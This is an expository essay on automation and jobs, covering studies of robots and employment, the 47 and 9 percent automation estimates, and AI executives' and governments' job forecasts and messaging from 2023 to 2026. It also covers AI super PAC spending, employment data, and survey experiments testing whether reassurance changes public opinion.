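Studies of individual firms usually make robots look better. Michael Koch and two colleagues reported in VoxEU that Spanish manufacturers increased employment by around 10 percent within four years of adopting robots. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, cited the result in *Spanish manufacturing firms increased their overall employment by 10 percent* (2019) as evidence that automation was not "a generalized threat to workers". But Koch and his colleagues had also found significant job losses at firms without robots.

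A firm that buys robots can add workers while its industry loses them. In a simple example, two firms each employ 100 people and make 100 units. One buys robots, so it needs only 0.7 workers per unit, and it cuts its price. It now sells 160 units and employs 112 people, while its rival sells 60 and employs 60. The firm with robots has grown by 12 percent, but the industry has gone from 200 workers to 172. If an economist uses the rival to represent what would have happened without robots, the robots will appear to have added 52 jobs at the firm that bought them.

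French manufacturers that adopted robots seem to have grown by taking business from competitors. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) studied 55,390 manufacturers, 598 of which adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. Hours worked rose by 10.9 percent at the adopters, according to MIT News' *Robots help some firms, even while workers across industries struggle*. But a 20-percentage-point increase in an industry's robot use was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in its total employment.

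The losses don't always exceed the gains. *Robots and Work*, a study of American plants from 2010 to 2022, found that employment rose by 15 percent at plants that adopted robots and fell at others, with a negligible effect on industries as a whole. Firms that buy robots tend to be more productive to begin with, so some would have grown anyway.

Some workers can lose pay even when their firm is growing. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) used Dutch tax records for 2009 to 2020 and found that firms that adopted robots raised employment by 4 percent. Wages fell by about 5.4 percent for workers whose tasks robots could do and rose by about 3.4 percent for the rest. When the economists compared the same workers over time, the loss shrank to 1 percent and the gain to 1.5 percent. Much of the original difference reflected the kind of workers these firms already employed.

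A plant manager who says robots will protect jobs at his plant may therefore be right, but a trade association that makes the same claim about a country needs evidence that also covers the manager's competitors and their suppliers.

In *Robots vs. Workers*, Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025) combined 644 estimates from 33 studies and found a minimal average effect on employment. The results were worse for the United States, manufacturing and middle-skilled jobs. This is strong evidence against mass unemployment from industrial robots. But the average mixes studies of firms with studies of regions and countries, so it can't be used to predict the effect on a particular group of workers.

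### The 47 percent and the 9 percent

While economists were measuring the effects robots had already had, others were estimating what computers might do next. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne gave the best-known estimate, that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

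Frey and Osborne began with government descriptions of 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 that seemed to be clear cases and labeled each one as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on these labels, using nine traits they thought hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave every occupation a probability of being automatable. Occupations that scored above 70 percent accounted for 47 percent of all jobs.

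Bank tellers scored 98 percent. The score was the model's estimate of the probability that tellers belonged with the occupations the researchers had labeled automatable, not the share of tellers who would lose their jobs. The method also counted either all of an occupation's workers or none of them. Retail salespeople scored 92 percent, so all of them, more than four million, went into the total.

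Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in a 2016 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that people with the same job title do different things. They used workers' own descriptions of their tasks in a survey to estimate a risk for each person instead of each occupation. The earlier study had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent risk of automation, but only about a quarter of them worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Using the same 70 percent threshold as that study, they found only 9 percent of American jobs at high risk. A later OECD paper put the average for 32 countries at 14 percent. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024) note in *Will robot replace workers?* that such studies significantly scaled down the original warning.

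The estimate fell from 47 to 9 percent because the method changed, not because of new information about machines. The method behind the lower figure has its own weakness, because it assumes that the tasks people do now will always need doing. It counts a teller's conversations with customers as protection against automation, but they gave tellers little protection once customers stopped coming in.

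Neither number was a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". People may keep doing a job that could technically be automated because the machine costs too much, and people who lose their jobs may find others. Acemoglu and Restrepo called such estimates "not informative" about the overall effect of automation, because the estimates leave out how other industries and occupations respond.

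Many readers took these estimates as forecasts anyway. In March 2017 the consultancy PwC said that 38 percent of American jobs "could potentially be at high risk of automation by the early 2030s", as quoted by Scripps News. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will US workers lose jobs to robots?* cited this figure to answer its headline's question with a yes. People who wanted to calm fears made the opposite mistake by taking the 9 percent figure to mean that the other 91 percent of workers were safe.

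The 47 percent figure was wrong as a prediction of joblessness. Between 2013 and 2023 American employers added about 20 million jobs, and average unemployment fell from 7.4 to 3.6 percent. The ranking of occupations behind it had mixed results. Teller jobs fell sharply, but the number of restaurant cooks, rated 96 percent likely to be automated, rose from about 1 million to 1.4 million. Some traits thought to protect jobs from automation also looked less protective by 2023, when software could produce passable writing and illustrations.

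### Washington in 2016 and 2017

The Obama White House used both estimates in its December 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which said that researchers thought 9 to 47 percent of jobs could be threatened over the next decade or so. Obama's advisers estimated that self-driving vehicles alone might threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. They did not predict mass unemployment, and they wanted the government to invest in AI because it would raise productivity. But they argued that policy would decide how widely people shared the gains. They recommended more education and training, stronger unemployment insurance, a higher minimum wage and wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the wages they lose when they have to take a lower-paid job.

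An earlier report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, had come out in October alongside a federal plan for AI research. The research plan fared better than the labor proposals. Obama had asked Congress for wage insurance in January 2016, but the Republican majority had not acted on it, and he had one month left in office when the December report appeared.

On March 24, 2017, Donald Trump's treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, took a very different position from the Obama administration. Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017) reported that he said at an event that the loss of human jobs to AI was "not even on our radar screen" and was 50 to 100 years away. Asked about robots, he said he was "not worried at all". Fortune (2017) described the outrage that followed. The critics included Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary.

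Mnuchin was answering a question specifically about AI, and AIER, a free-market research institute, pointed out that he had separately discussed automation replacing low-paid jobs. He also used a narrow definition of AI. According to Engadget's *Treasury secretary doesn't see AI as a threat to jobs* (2017), he left out self-driving cars because they used "real technology we have today". Under a definition that excludes whatever already works, AI could always be described as 50 years away. By any ordinary definition he was wrong by decades, since some employers were citing AI as a reason for job cuts by 2023.

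Mnuchin's remark does not appear to have stopped a law. Congress had ignored wage insurance before he spoke, so wage insurance doesn't count as a *foreclosed policy*. The tax law he helped pass in December 2017 made robots cheaper to buy by letting businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, but its supporters presented it as encouraging investment in general. The administration also took some interest in retraining. President Donald Trump ordered an expansion of apprenticeships in June 2017 and created a national council on worker training in July 2018. In February 2019, less than two years after Mnuchin's remark, Trump signed an order on AI that called for training workers to develop and use it.

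## What AI companies and governments have said about jobs, 2023–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than six years after Steven Mnuchin said that AI was not on his radar screen. Until then, people who sold machines had mostly tried to calm fears about them. Charles Knight, who made his living from mechanized printing, had done so, as had IBM's salesmen, who told customers that a computer could do only what people told it to do. In the 2020s some sellers raised the alarm themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *The Atlantic* in July 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". The heads of Anthropic and of Microsoft's AI division later gave dates for job losses.

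*AI labor messaging* means public statements by governments, AI companies and their lobby groups about what AI will do to jobs. It includes both warnings and reassurances, and some companies have issued both within a few weeks.

### Google's use of the 1966 commission

The older kind of reassurance continued too. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai et al., January 2024) used the history of technology to argue that AI was unlikely to cause mass unemployment. Its six authors all worked for Google or its parent company, Alphabet, and included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat.

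They supported their case with the best-known sentence from President Johnson's commission on automation, but misquoted it, writing that the commission recognized "the basic fact that technology destroys jobs, but not work". The commission actually wrote, "The basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work." They also dated the commission to "nearly seven decades ago", when it had reported just under 58 years earlier.

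The missing context changes the quotation's meaning more than the altered wording does. The commission had made its claim conditional on policies that kept purchasing power growing, and it had recommended public jobs and an income floor. In the heading above the quotation, Ben-Ishai and colleagues wrote that technology had not led to massive job losses. Their own policy agenda included investment in AI infrastructure, training and help for people changing jobs, and wider adoption of AI, but not public jobs or an income floor.

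To their credit, they wrote that there was "no guarantee that displaced workers would be reemployed", and that programs for workers displaced by foreign trade had often proved insufficient.

Some of their evidence has the same weakness as the manufacturers' pamphlet of 1954, which compared new chauffeurs' jobs with lost teamsters' jobs. Ben-Ishai and colleagues wrote that personal computers had created at least 19 million American jobs between 1970 and 2015 and eliminated 3.5 million, but this comparison does not show what happened to the typists who lost their jobs. They also cited a finding that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator. But an occupation counts as eliminated only when nobody does it anymore, so the finding leaves out telephone operators, although more than three-quarters of their jobs have disappeared since 1970.

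### Amodei's warning in May 2025

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported on May 28, 2025, that he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

These figures became the best-known part of Amodei's warning, but they are the reporters' paraphrase. The reporters quoted him directly on a possible future in which doctors can cure cancer, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". He said that producers of the technology had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", and he wanted companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" it.

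Amodei also suggested a "token tax", which would take perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it. Axios added that this could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as he expected. But at 3 percent, the tax would raise $1 trillion in a year only if AI companies' revenue reached about $33 trillion, more than the American economy produced in 2025.

Critics told Amodei he was "just hyping it up", and he had spent the day on stage promoting his company's newest models. A claim that software can do half of all junior office work also gives customers a reason to buy it. But most sellers don't ask the government to tax them, and Amodei acknowledged that the tax he proposed was not in his economic interest.

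In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei explained why AI might differ from earlier machines. He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace people at lower skill levels first and then move up (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). When power looms displaced hand weavers, the looms could not also do the new jobs in offices and railroads. If AI can learn new tasks as quickly as people can, the economy may keep creating work but not for people, in which case what Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect would fail.

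### Suleyman's prediction about tasks

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, gave a much shorter timetable in an interview that the *Financial Times* published on February 11, 2026. Accountants Daily quotes him as expecting "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, and said AI would fully automate "most of those tasks" within 12 to 18 months.

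Microsoft's AI chief was talking about tasks, and the newspaper's post about the interview, which TechSpot reproduced, also referred to tasks. Other outlets turned his prediction into one about jobs. The headline of ARY News' *Microsoft AI chief predicts end of white-collar work in 18 months* (2026) is wrong, although the article quotes him correctly. Fortune (2026) wrote that law and business graduates would be "out of luck" in 18 months. The business press repeated the prediction in May, and a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), described the 18 months as the time left "before our jobs are completely absorbed by AI".

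Suleyman's statement was alarming even when quoted accurately. If software fully automates most of an accountant's tasks, her employer may need fewer accountants even though the occupation still exists. Whether it does depends on how demand for accounting changes, which the misquoted versions didn't mention.

### The softer statements of May and June 2026

On May 5, 2026, Amodei appeared in New York with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he now said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and the 10 percent expands to fill their time. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient.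 Almost immediately, Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption".

Dimon said that capitalist society was "very good at recreating jobs" and that life generally got better, though "not always if that town loses a factory". Both men supported retraining and help for people whose wages fell. Dimon cited US aid for workers displaced by trade as a model, but admitted that it had not worked because the benefits were too hard to get.

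Three weeks later Altman spoke by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". He said he had let AI answer some of his messages but had gone back to writing some himself, because people care about dealing with a person. They may care more when the person is OpenAI's chief executive than when it is a claims clerk. Altman also defended his earlier warnings, saying that he had seen a real risk and that "it still may" happen. Commonwealth Bank was one of several large companies that had announced that AI was replacing some of their jobs.

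Suleyman followed on June 8 in a podcast interview (listed in Metacast's *Microsoft AI chief thinks superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, 2026). He said he expected AI to help white-collar workers complete tasks, not to replace their roles, according to *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026). *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) treated this as a reversal. It was partly a clarification, since in February he had not predicted the end of white-collar jobs. But he does seem to have retreated, because "mundane tasks" is a much smaller claim than "most, if not all, professional tasks".

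Mousicos grouped Amodei with the other two and wrote that Amodei had once predicted the loss of all white-collar jobs. That exaggerates Amodei's warning, and he had not abandoned it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" but saw "a decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss, which he wrote might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

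In a policy framework published the same month, Anthropic (2026) wrote, "We are not seeking job displacement," and proposed measures that would expand as unemployment rose. At about 5 percent unemployment, these include wage insurance, tax credits for employers that keep and redeploy staff, and investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies. At about 10 percent, the company would support longer unemployment benefits and rules to manage the pace of displacement. It argued that such rules must apply to every company because any firm that slows down alone loses business to its competitors.

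The unemployment rate is a convenient trigger, but it falls when discouraged people stop looking for work, which was Killingsworth's old objection. Anthropic recommends watching labor force participation, wages and workers' share of national income as well.

### When AI does 90 percent of a job

Amodei's example in May involves the same arithmetic as the price elasticity of demand. If AI does 90 percent of the work and people spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent, each worker can produce ten times as much. Everyone keeps their job only if customers buy ten times as much, or a hundred times as much if AI does 99 percent of the work.

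The table below starts with 100 workers and assumes that AI costs nothing, that employers pass on the whole saving, and that people still do whatever AI cannot.

| Share of the job automated | Output per worker | Workers if elasticity is 0.5 | Workers if elasticity is 1.0 | Workers if elasticity is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 71 | 100 | 141 |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 32 | 100 | 316 |
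| 99 percent | 100 times | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The last column, where elasticity is above one, shows the Jevons paradox. The paradox holds only in some markets at some times. Many people who now go without a lawyer would probably hire one at a tenth of the price, but a company needs only one set of annual accounts however cheap they become. The figure of 1,000 workers is unrealistic because it requires sales to grow a thousandfold, but Bessen found that elasticities in cotton, steel and cars fell as customers got enough of the product.

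As AI improves, the reassurance in Amodei's example depends on ever larger increases in sales. When AI can also do the last 10 percent of the work, the reassurance no longer applies.

### Why the message softened

Altman said he had changed his mind because the job losses he expected had not arrived. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reached a similar conclusion from labor market data in July. Such evidence is a good reason to soften a forecast, but Altman cited no employment figures in Sydney.

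Public hostility is a second possible explanation. By 2026 many voters disliked AI data centers and worried about their jobs. The introduction to Suleyman's June interview, *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, lists "negative polling and political pushback" among the topics. In his article on Amodei's May remarks, Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei had either changed his view or found the "bloodbath" language too damaging while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon and faced uncertain regulation.

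The companies also had commercial interests, but these do not explain the direction of the change very well. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly at a valuation of $1 trillion, Reuters reported. Amodei was addressing the financial industry, whose staff would have to cooperate with the software for it to be useful. Yet commercial interests were just as strong in February, when Suleyman's alarming prediction came alongside talk of capturing a large share of the business software market, according to TechSpot. Investors may like to hear that a product can do most professional work, while voters and employees may not.

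All three explanations fit Altman and Suleyman, and their public statements give no reason to prefer one. Public relations is a less convincing explanation for Amodei, because within weeks of softening his message he was again writing about permanent job loss and proposing a basic income funded by taxes on companies like his.

### Academies, fellowships and the word "automation"

Some companies offered training as well as statements. Meta announced an academy to train tradespeople to build its data centers, Anthropic created "Claude Corps" to place young people in nonprofits, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined a program to train teachers to use AI. In *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz*, Branch (2026) called these efforts a "rehabilitation campaign" for an unpopular industry, though he accepted that the programs might help some participants. He works for Public Citizen, an advocacy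 group that campaigns for tighter AI regulation.

Like Armour's automation fund, the programs provide real help on a scale the company chooses. They also serve the companies' needs, since Meta needs electricians and the other two programs teach people to use AI products. None of the three is mainly for office workers who have lost their jobs to AI.

In October 2025 *The New York Times* described internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. According to the *Times*, the documents also discussed replacing "automation" and "A.I." with terms such as "advanced technology", and "robot" with "cobot", which suggests a machine that works alongside people. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy, and that it was not telling executives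 to avoid those words.

There was some basis for expecting a new name to reassure workers, since factory workers in the poll that Benjamin Fairless cited in 1955 favored "new and improved machines" and opposed "automation". But warehouse workers can usually see whether a machine is helping them or doing their job, so the reassurance is unlikely to last.

### Political groups and the 2026 midterms

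The industry spent far more openly on elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and opposes rules that it thinks would hold back AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, reports that it raised $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, and from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

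Its main opponent was Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants AI safety rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions on the condition that the group not spend the money on elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the same network, which also runs super PACs.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. About $21.3 million, or 42 percent, went to supporting or attacking one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. The networks then became much more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and the largest network had put its modest general election money mostly into safe seats. The observers Sledge interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI was, though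 the groups may also have backed sure winners simply to gain allies in Congress.

Their advertisements seldom tried to change anyone's mind about AI. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mentioned AI. One group that got money from Leading the Future praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's side also praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience. One of its super PACs, Jobs and Democracy, ran an advertisement for a Texas Democrat that did not mention AI either.

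These advertisements made no attempt to persuade people that AI would not harm employment, so they do not count as a reassurance campaign. The National Association of Manufacturers had tried to win over the public in the hope that Congress would follow, whereas the AI groups tried to get their preferred candidates elected to Congress, which can work even when voters distrust AI. Leading the Future does not seem to have had much success in 2026. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety ones did well.

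### The Trump administration's position on jobs

In May 2025 Axios described President Trump as quiet on the risk AI posed to jobs. Two months later the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, its main policy document on the technology, which promised that AI would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". The plan also said that building data centers and power plants would create well-paid jobs. It did not forecast how many people AI would displace.

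The plan did prepare for some job losses. It called for a Labor Department research center to study AI's effects on the labor market, and for the department to use existing discretionary money, where appropriate, to retrain people who lost their jobs to AI. The Obama White House had recommended a much larger response in 2016.

On June 10, 2026, Trump told reporters that he would soon meet executives from AI companies to discuss "giving back something to the public". He said that if they agreed, "the public will become very rich" (Fortune, 2026). He spoke of sharing the industry's gains but made no promise about jobs, and he did not say how much the companies would give or to whom.

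His best-known remarks on AI came in September 2026, when he called fears about it a "hoax" and said that "the robots will not be taking over". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) shows that he was dismissing warnings that AI could escape human control, along with calls for safety regulation, so the remarks should not count as a statement about employment.

### Employment data through November 2026

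The national figures show no sign of the mass unemployment Amodei warned of. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.2 percent in June. However, employers cut 6,000 jobs in November and hiring stalled, according to HRD America's report on the figures (December 2026). The unemployment rate can be low even when people who need a new job struggle to find one, because most people in the workforce already have a job.

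Companies have blamed few layoffs on AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals by US employers in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its previous trend. That gain is larger than the AI layoffs, but few laid-off workers in fields such as graphic design will move into trades such as electrical work.

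The count of layoffs could be too high or too low. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Altman accused some companies of blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, although he still expected more displacement. Other companies may prefer not to mention AI, and the count leaves out jobs that employers eliminate by not replacing people who quit. The same Fortune article describes a survey of thousands of executives in four countries. Nearly 90 percent said that AI had not affected employment at their companies over the previous three years, but most of that period came before companies could use AI agents that complete long tasks on their own.

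In the July 2026 essay that Lichtenberg summarizes, McCrory found that people whose work includes many tasks that customers use Claude to automate had seen no rise in unemployment relative to people in jobs less exposed to AI. He also pointed out that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's database. The second point resembles the argument behind the 9 percent estimate of 2016 and has the same weakness, since demand for the remaining tasks can fall too.

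His comparison also misses graduates who have never had a job. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so these graduates belong to no occupation and don't count toward the unemployment rate of lawyers or analysts.

The evidence on young people is less reassuring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues used payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to others since generative AI became widespread. They allowed for cutbacks that affected whole companies, but their method is less able to rule out causes that hit junior staff in particular occupations, such as overhiring of programmers during the pandemic. McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, likewise found in his July update that hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles had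 softened over the past year. He and the company's chief executive therefore agree that young workers are most at risk, though they disagree about how large the danger is.

Automation has often harmed young people. German factories that adopted robots mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young ones. But young women in American cities that switched to dial telephones found other work, except when the switch came during the Depression. Researchers will have to track both the employment and earnings of this generation of graduates for several years to learn which pattern AI is following.

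### The July 2026 warning and the forecasts still open

Bramwell (2026), in *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*, reported that on July 13, 2026, a group of economists and technology leaders warned that AI could bring "large-scale job displacement" and urged governments, companies and the public to prepare. By October, however, the experts in Hallas (2026), *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions*, thought the jobs picture was far better than the industry's leaders had forecast.

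Good employment figures in the autumn do not refute the July warning, which said only that something *could* happen. In 1964 "The Triple Revolution" predicted "no significant job creation" by private companies, and a few years of data proved it wrong. The July warning was safer, but because no employment report can contradict it, it gives a government little guidance on when to act or how much to spend.

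Some of the executives' claims are easier to check, because they came with dates.

| Speaker | Claim | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20 percent | May 2026 to May 2030 | 4.0 percent in November |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks | February to August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman, May 2026 | No "jobs apocalypse" | No date | No figure to test |
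| McCrory, July 2026 | AI will not noticeably raise unemployment within a year | July 2027 | Holding so far |

The early part of the period Amodei gave has passed without a rise in unemployment. For the rate to reach even 10 percent, about ten million more Americans would have to be out of work. That could still happen by 2030, but a recession could also cause much of the increase. The slump of the 1930s put many people out of work, and many blamed machines. Employment figures can't settle Suleyman's forecast, because AI could become able to do most of an accountant's tasks well before accounting firms reorganize their work around it. AT&T, for example, took decades to replace its operators with switching equipment that already worked.

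## Whether reassurance changes public trust and policy preferences

In the fall of 2026, Americans remained gloomy about AI and work even though unemployment was low and several AI executives had softened their warnings. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported an October poll of more than 7,300 adults by the research firm CivicScience. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 percentage points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs.

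A result like that measures a belief about jobs, not trust in the companies making promises or support for any particular policy. People combine the three in different ways. Someone may expect AI to destroy jobs and still oppose taxing it, or believe a company's reassurance but want a law in case the company is wrong. A campaign can therefore calm people without changing what they want from government.

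### What pollsters asked

Small changes in wording can reverse a poll's result. In a poll that Benjamin Fairless cited in 1955, factory workers welcomed new machines but opposed "automation".

Later polls differ by much more than one word. For *The End of Work Feels Near* (2024), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg asked American and German workers in early 2019 about digital technologies in general. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues asked about robots and AI separately in late 2024. Anthropic (2026) published a very large survey, carried out by the polling company YouGov, of Americans' hopes and fears about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked employed Americans about their own jobs.

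| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll cited by Fairless, 1955 | More than 1,000 factory workers | More "automation" | Opposed by three to two |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2019 | Control group from a sample of 5,147 workers and jobseekers, US and Germany | Effect of digital technologies on unemployment | More than half expected a rise |
| Battiston and colleagues, 2024 | Control group of 3,304 adults in the US, Germany and Italy | Effect of AI on the number of jobs | 66 percent expected fewer jobs |
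| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Nearly 52,000 Americans | Fears about AI | 64 percent feared job loss |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Employed people in a sample of 1,330 adults | Losing one's own job or hours to AI | 41 percent somewhat or very worried |

These figures do not form a trend because the surveys measured different things in different groups. People who expect fewer jobs are making a forecast, but people can fear job loss even when they think the risk is small. Arntz and colleagues also excluded people over 55 and people outside the labor force. Surveys that repeat the same questions measure change better. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes to AI had improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, including on its effect on jobs. The shift was sharpest among young adults.

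Across differently worded surveys, people worry more about jobs in general than about their own. TechSpot reported a Pew Research Center survey from the 2010s in which 72 percent of American adults worried about a future where robots and computers replace human workers, but only 30 percent thought their own job was under threat. In 2019 Arntz and colleagues found that just over a quarter of their respondents were at least somewhat concerned about losing their job to automation within five years. The two worries were almost unrelated, with a correlation below 0.1. Reassurance about total employment may therefore do little for workers worried about their own jobs.

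### Anthropic's staff and the public

Charles Knight and the American manufacturers of the 1930s both blamed criticism on ignorance. If they were right, the people who know a technology best should expect the least harm from it. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions in August 2026.

Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do but not about what it would be able to do in the future. Among staff, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, while only 5 percent of American workers thought the same about their own work.

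Among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. If the public came to share the staff's view of AI's abilities, it might well become more worried about jobs. An AI company that tries to calm people by teaching them about its products could therefore have the opposite effect.

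Anthropic's employees are hardly neutral, however, because they chose to work on AI and use it every day, often for programming, where it is especially capable. The surveys also differed slightly. The public could answer "don't know", and 12 to 21 percent did, depending on the question, whereas staff could only skip a question. Sacher and colleagues left the "don't know" answers out of the results.

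Other experts are less pessimistic than the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes wide gaps between experts' and the public's views on employment. In a survey that Pew published in 2025, 64 percent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 percent of AI experts. Knowing more about AI evidently does not make people consistently more or less pessimistic about jobs.

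### Experiments that tested reassurance

Researchers can measure the effect of a message by choosing at random who reads it. The groups should then be alike in everything else, so a difference in their answers should come from the message.

Arntz and colleagues divided their 5,147 respondents into four groups. One read that digital technologies do "not necessarily lead to a decline in employment", because they can make firms more competitive. The text cited a study of robots in 17 countries, which found that total hours worked had not fallen. Another group read that, according to the same study, robots had shifted employment from less to more qualified workers. The other two groups received no information, and one of them answered the policy questions before those on automation.

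The reassurance reduced concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, it moved the average reader from the 50th percentile of worry to about the 44th. This reduction is similar to the difference in worry between people in the United States who trust the government and those who don't. The reassurance did not significantly reduce readers' concern about their own jobs or about unskilled workers. The message about shifts in employment had little effect, probably because nearly 90 percent of people already expected automation to affect social groups unequally.

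The reassurance did not change average support for redistribution, aid to the poor, unemployment benefits or training, but reactions varied with people's earlier views of technology. Optimists wanted less government help after reading it, and people with neutral views wanted slightly more. Pessimists became less worried but did not change their minds about policy. Arntz and colleagues suggest that some neutral readers may have come to see the problem as small enough for government to solve.

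Their text was also more cautious than most campaign messages, though it may still have been too optimistic for American readers, given the job losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed to robots.

Battiston and colleagues compared reassurance with alarm. In October and November 2024, they showed 11,418 people in three countries one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a petition on the subject.

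| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene (64 percent with no statement) | Willing to sign a petition (45 percent with no statement) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3 points |
| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No significant change |

Reassurance moved opinion in the direction a sponsor would want, but alarm moved it about two and a half times as far. The balanced statement also increased demand for intervention. Many recent statements by AI executives are closer to the balanced statement than to the optimistic one, since the executives predict new work and warn of disruption in the same interview. If the result carries over, such statements may increase pressure for new laws even when meant to reassure.

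The effects on specific policies were less clear-cut. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution. The optimistic and balanced statements also raised support for innovation tax credits by more than three points. Each statement combined a forecast with a policy promise, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of hearing that jobs are safe from that of hearing a politician promise to support AI.

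These effects did not last. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups on policy. Arntz and colleagues surveyed their American respondents again after four weeks, but the results were inconclusive. The effects of reassurance can last longer on other subjects. *Perceptions of Labor Market Trends* (2023) describes an experiment by Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth in which evidence that immigration had not harmed the labor market raised support for immigration, and the effect persisted.

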